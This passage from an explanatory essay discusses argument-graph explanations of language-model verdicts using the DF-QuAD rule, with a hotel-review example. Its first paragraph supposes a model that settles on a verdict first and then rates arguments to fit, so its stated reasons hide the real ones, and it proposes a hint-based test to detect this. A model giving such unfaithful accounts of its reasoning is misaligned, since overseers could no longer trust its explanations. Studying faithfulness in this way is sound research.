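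The model may have computed a verdict of true before it wrote anything, and then rated the arguments to match. In that case, the graph would show correctly how the ratings led to the verdict but leave out the real reason for it. We could test for this by adding an irrelevant hint to the prompts, such as a remark that the user believes the claim. If the ratings shifted in favour of the claim but none of the arguments mentioned the hint, the arguments would not be the model's real reasons.

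*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), by some of the same researchers, continues this work and also uses an argument graph with the DF-QuAD rule. Refining the graph or the rule can improve the verdicts, but the question about the ratings remains open as long as they come from a network that nobody has explained.

The same method could classify hotel reviews. A language model could generate one argument that a review is fake because it describes no specific part of the hotel, and another that it is genuine because it complains about the price. The system could then use DF-QuAD to decide between them. Unlike the written explanations that Naveed and colleagues tested, these arguments would determine the label. But they would explain only the new system's label, so explaining why an existing spam filter blocked a message would still require a method that examines the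 filter.
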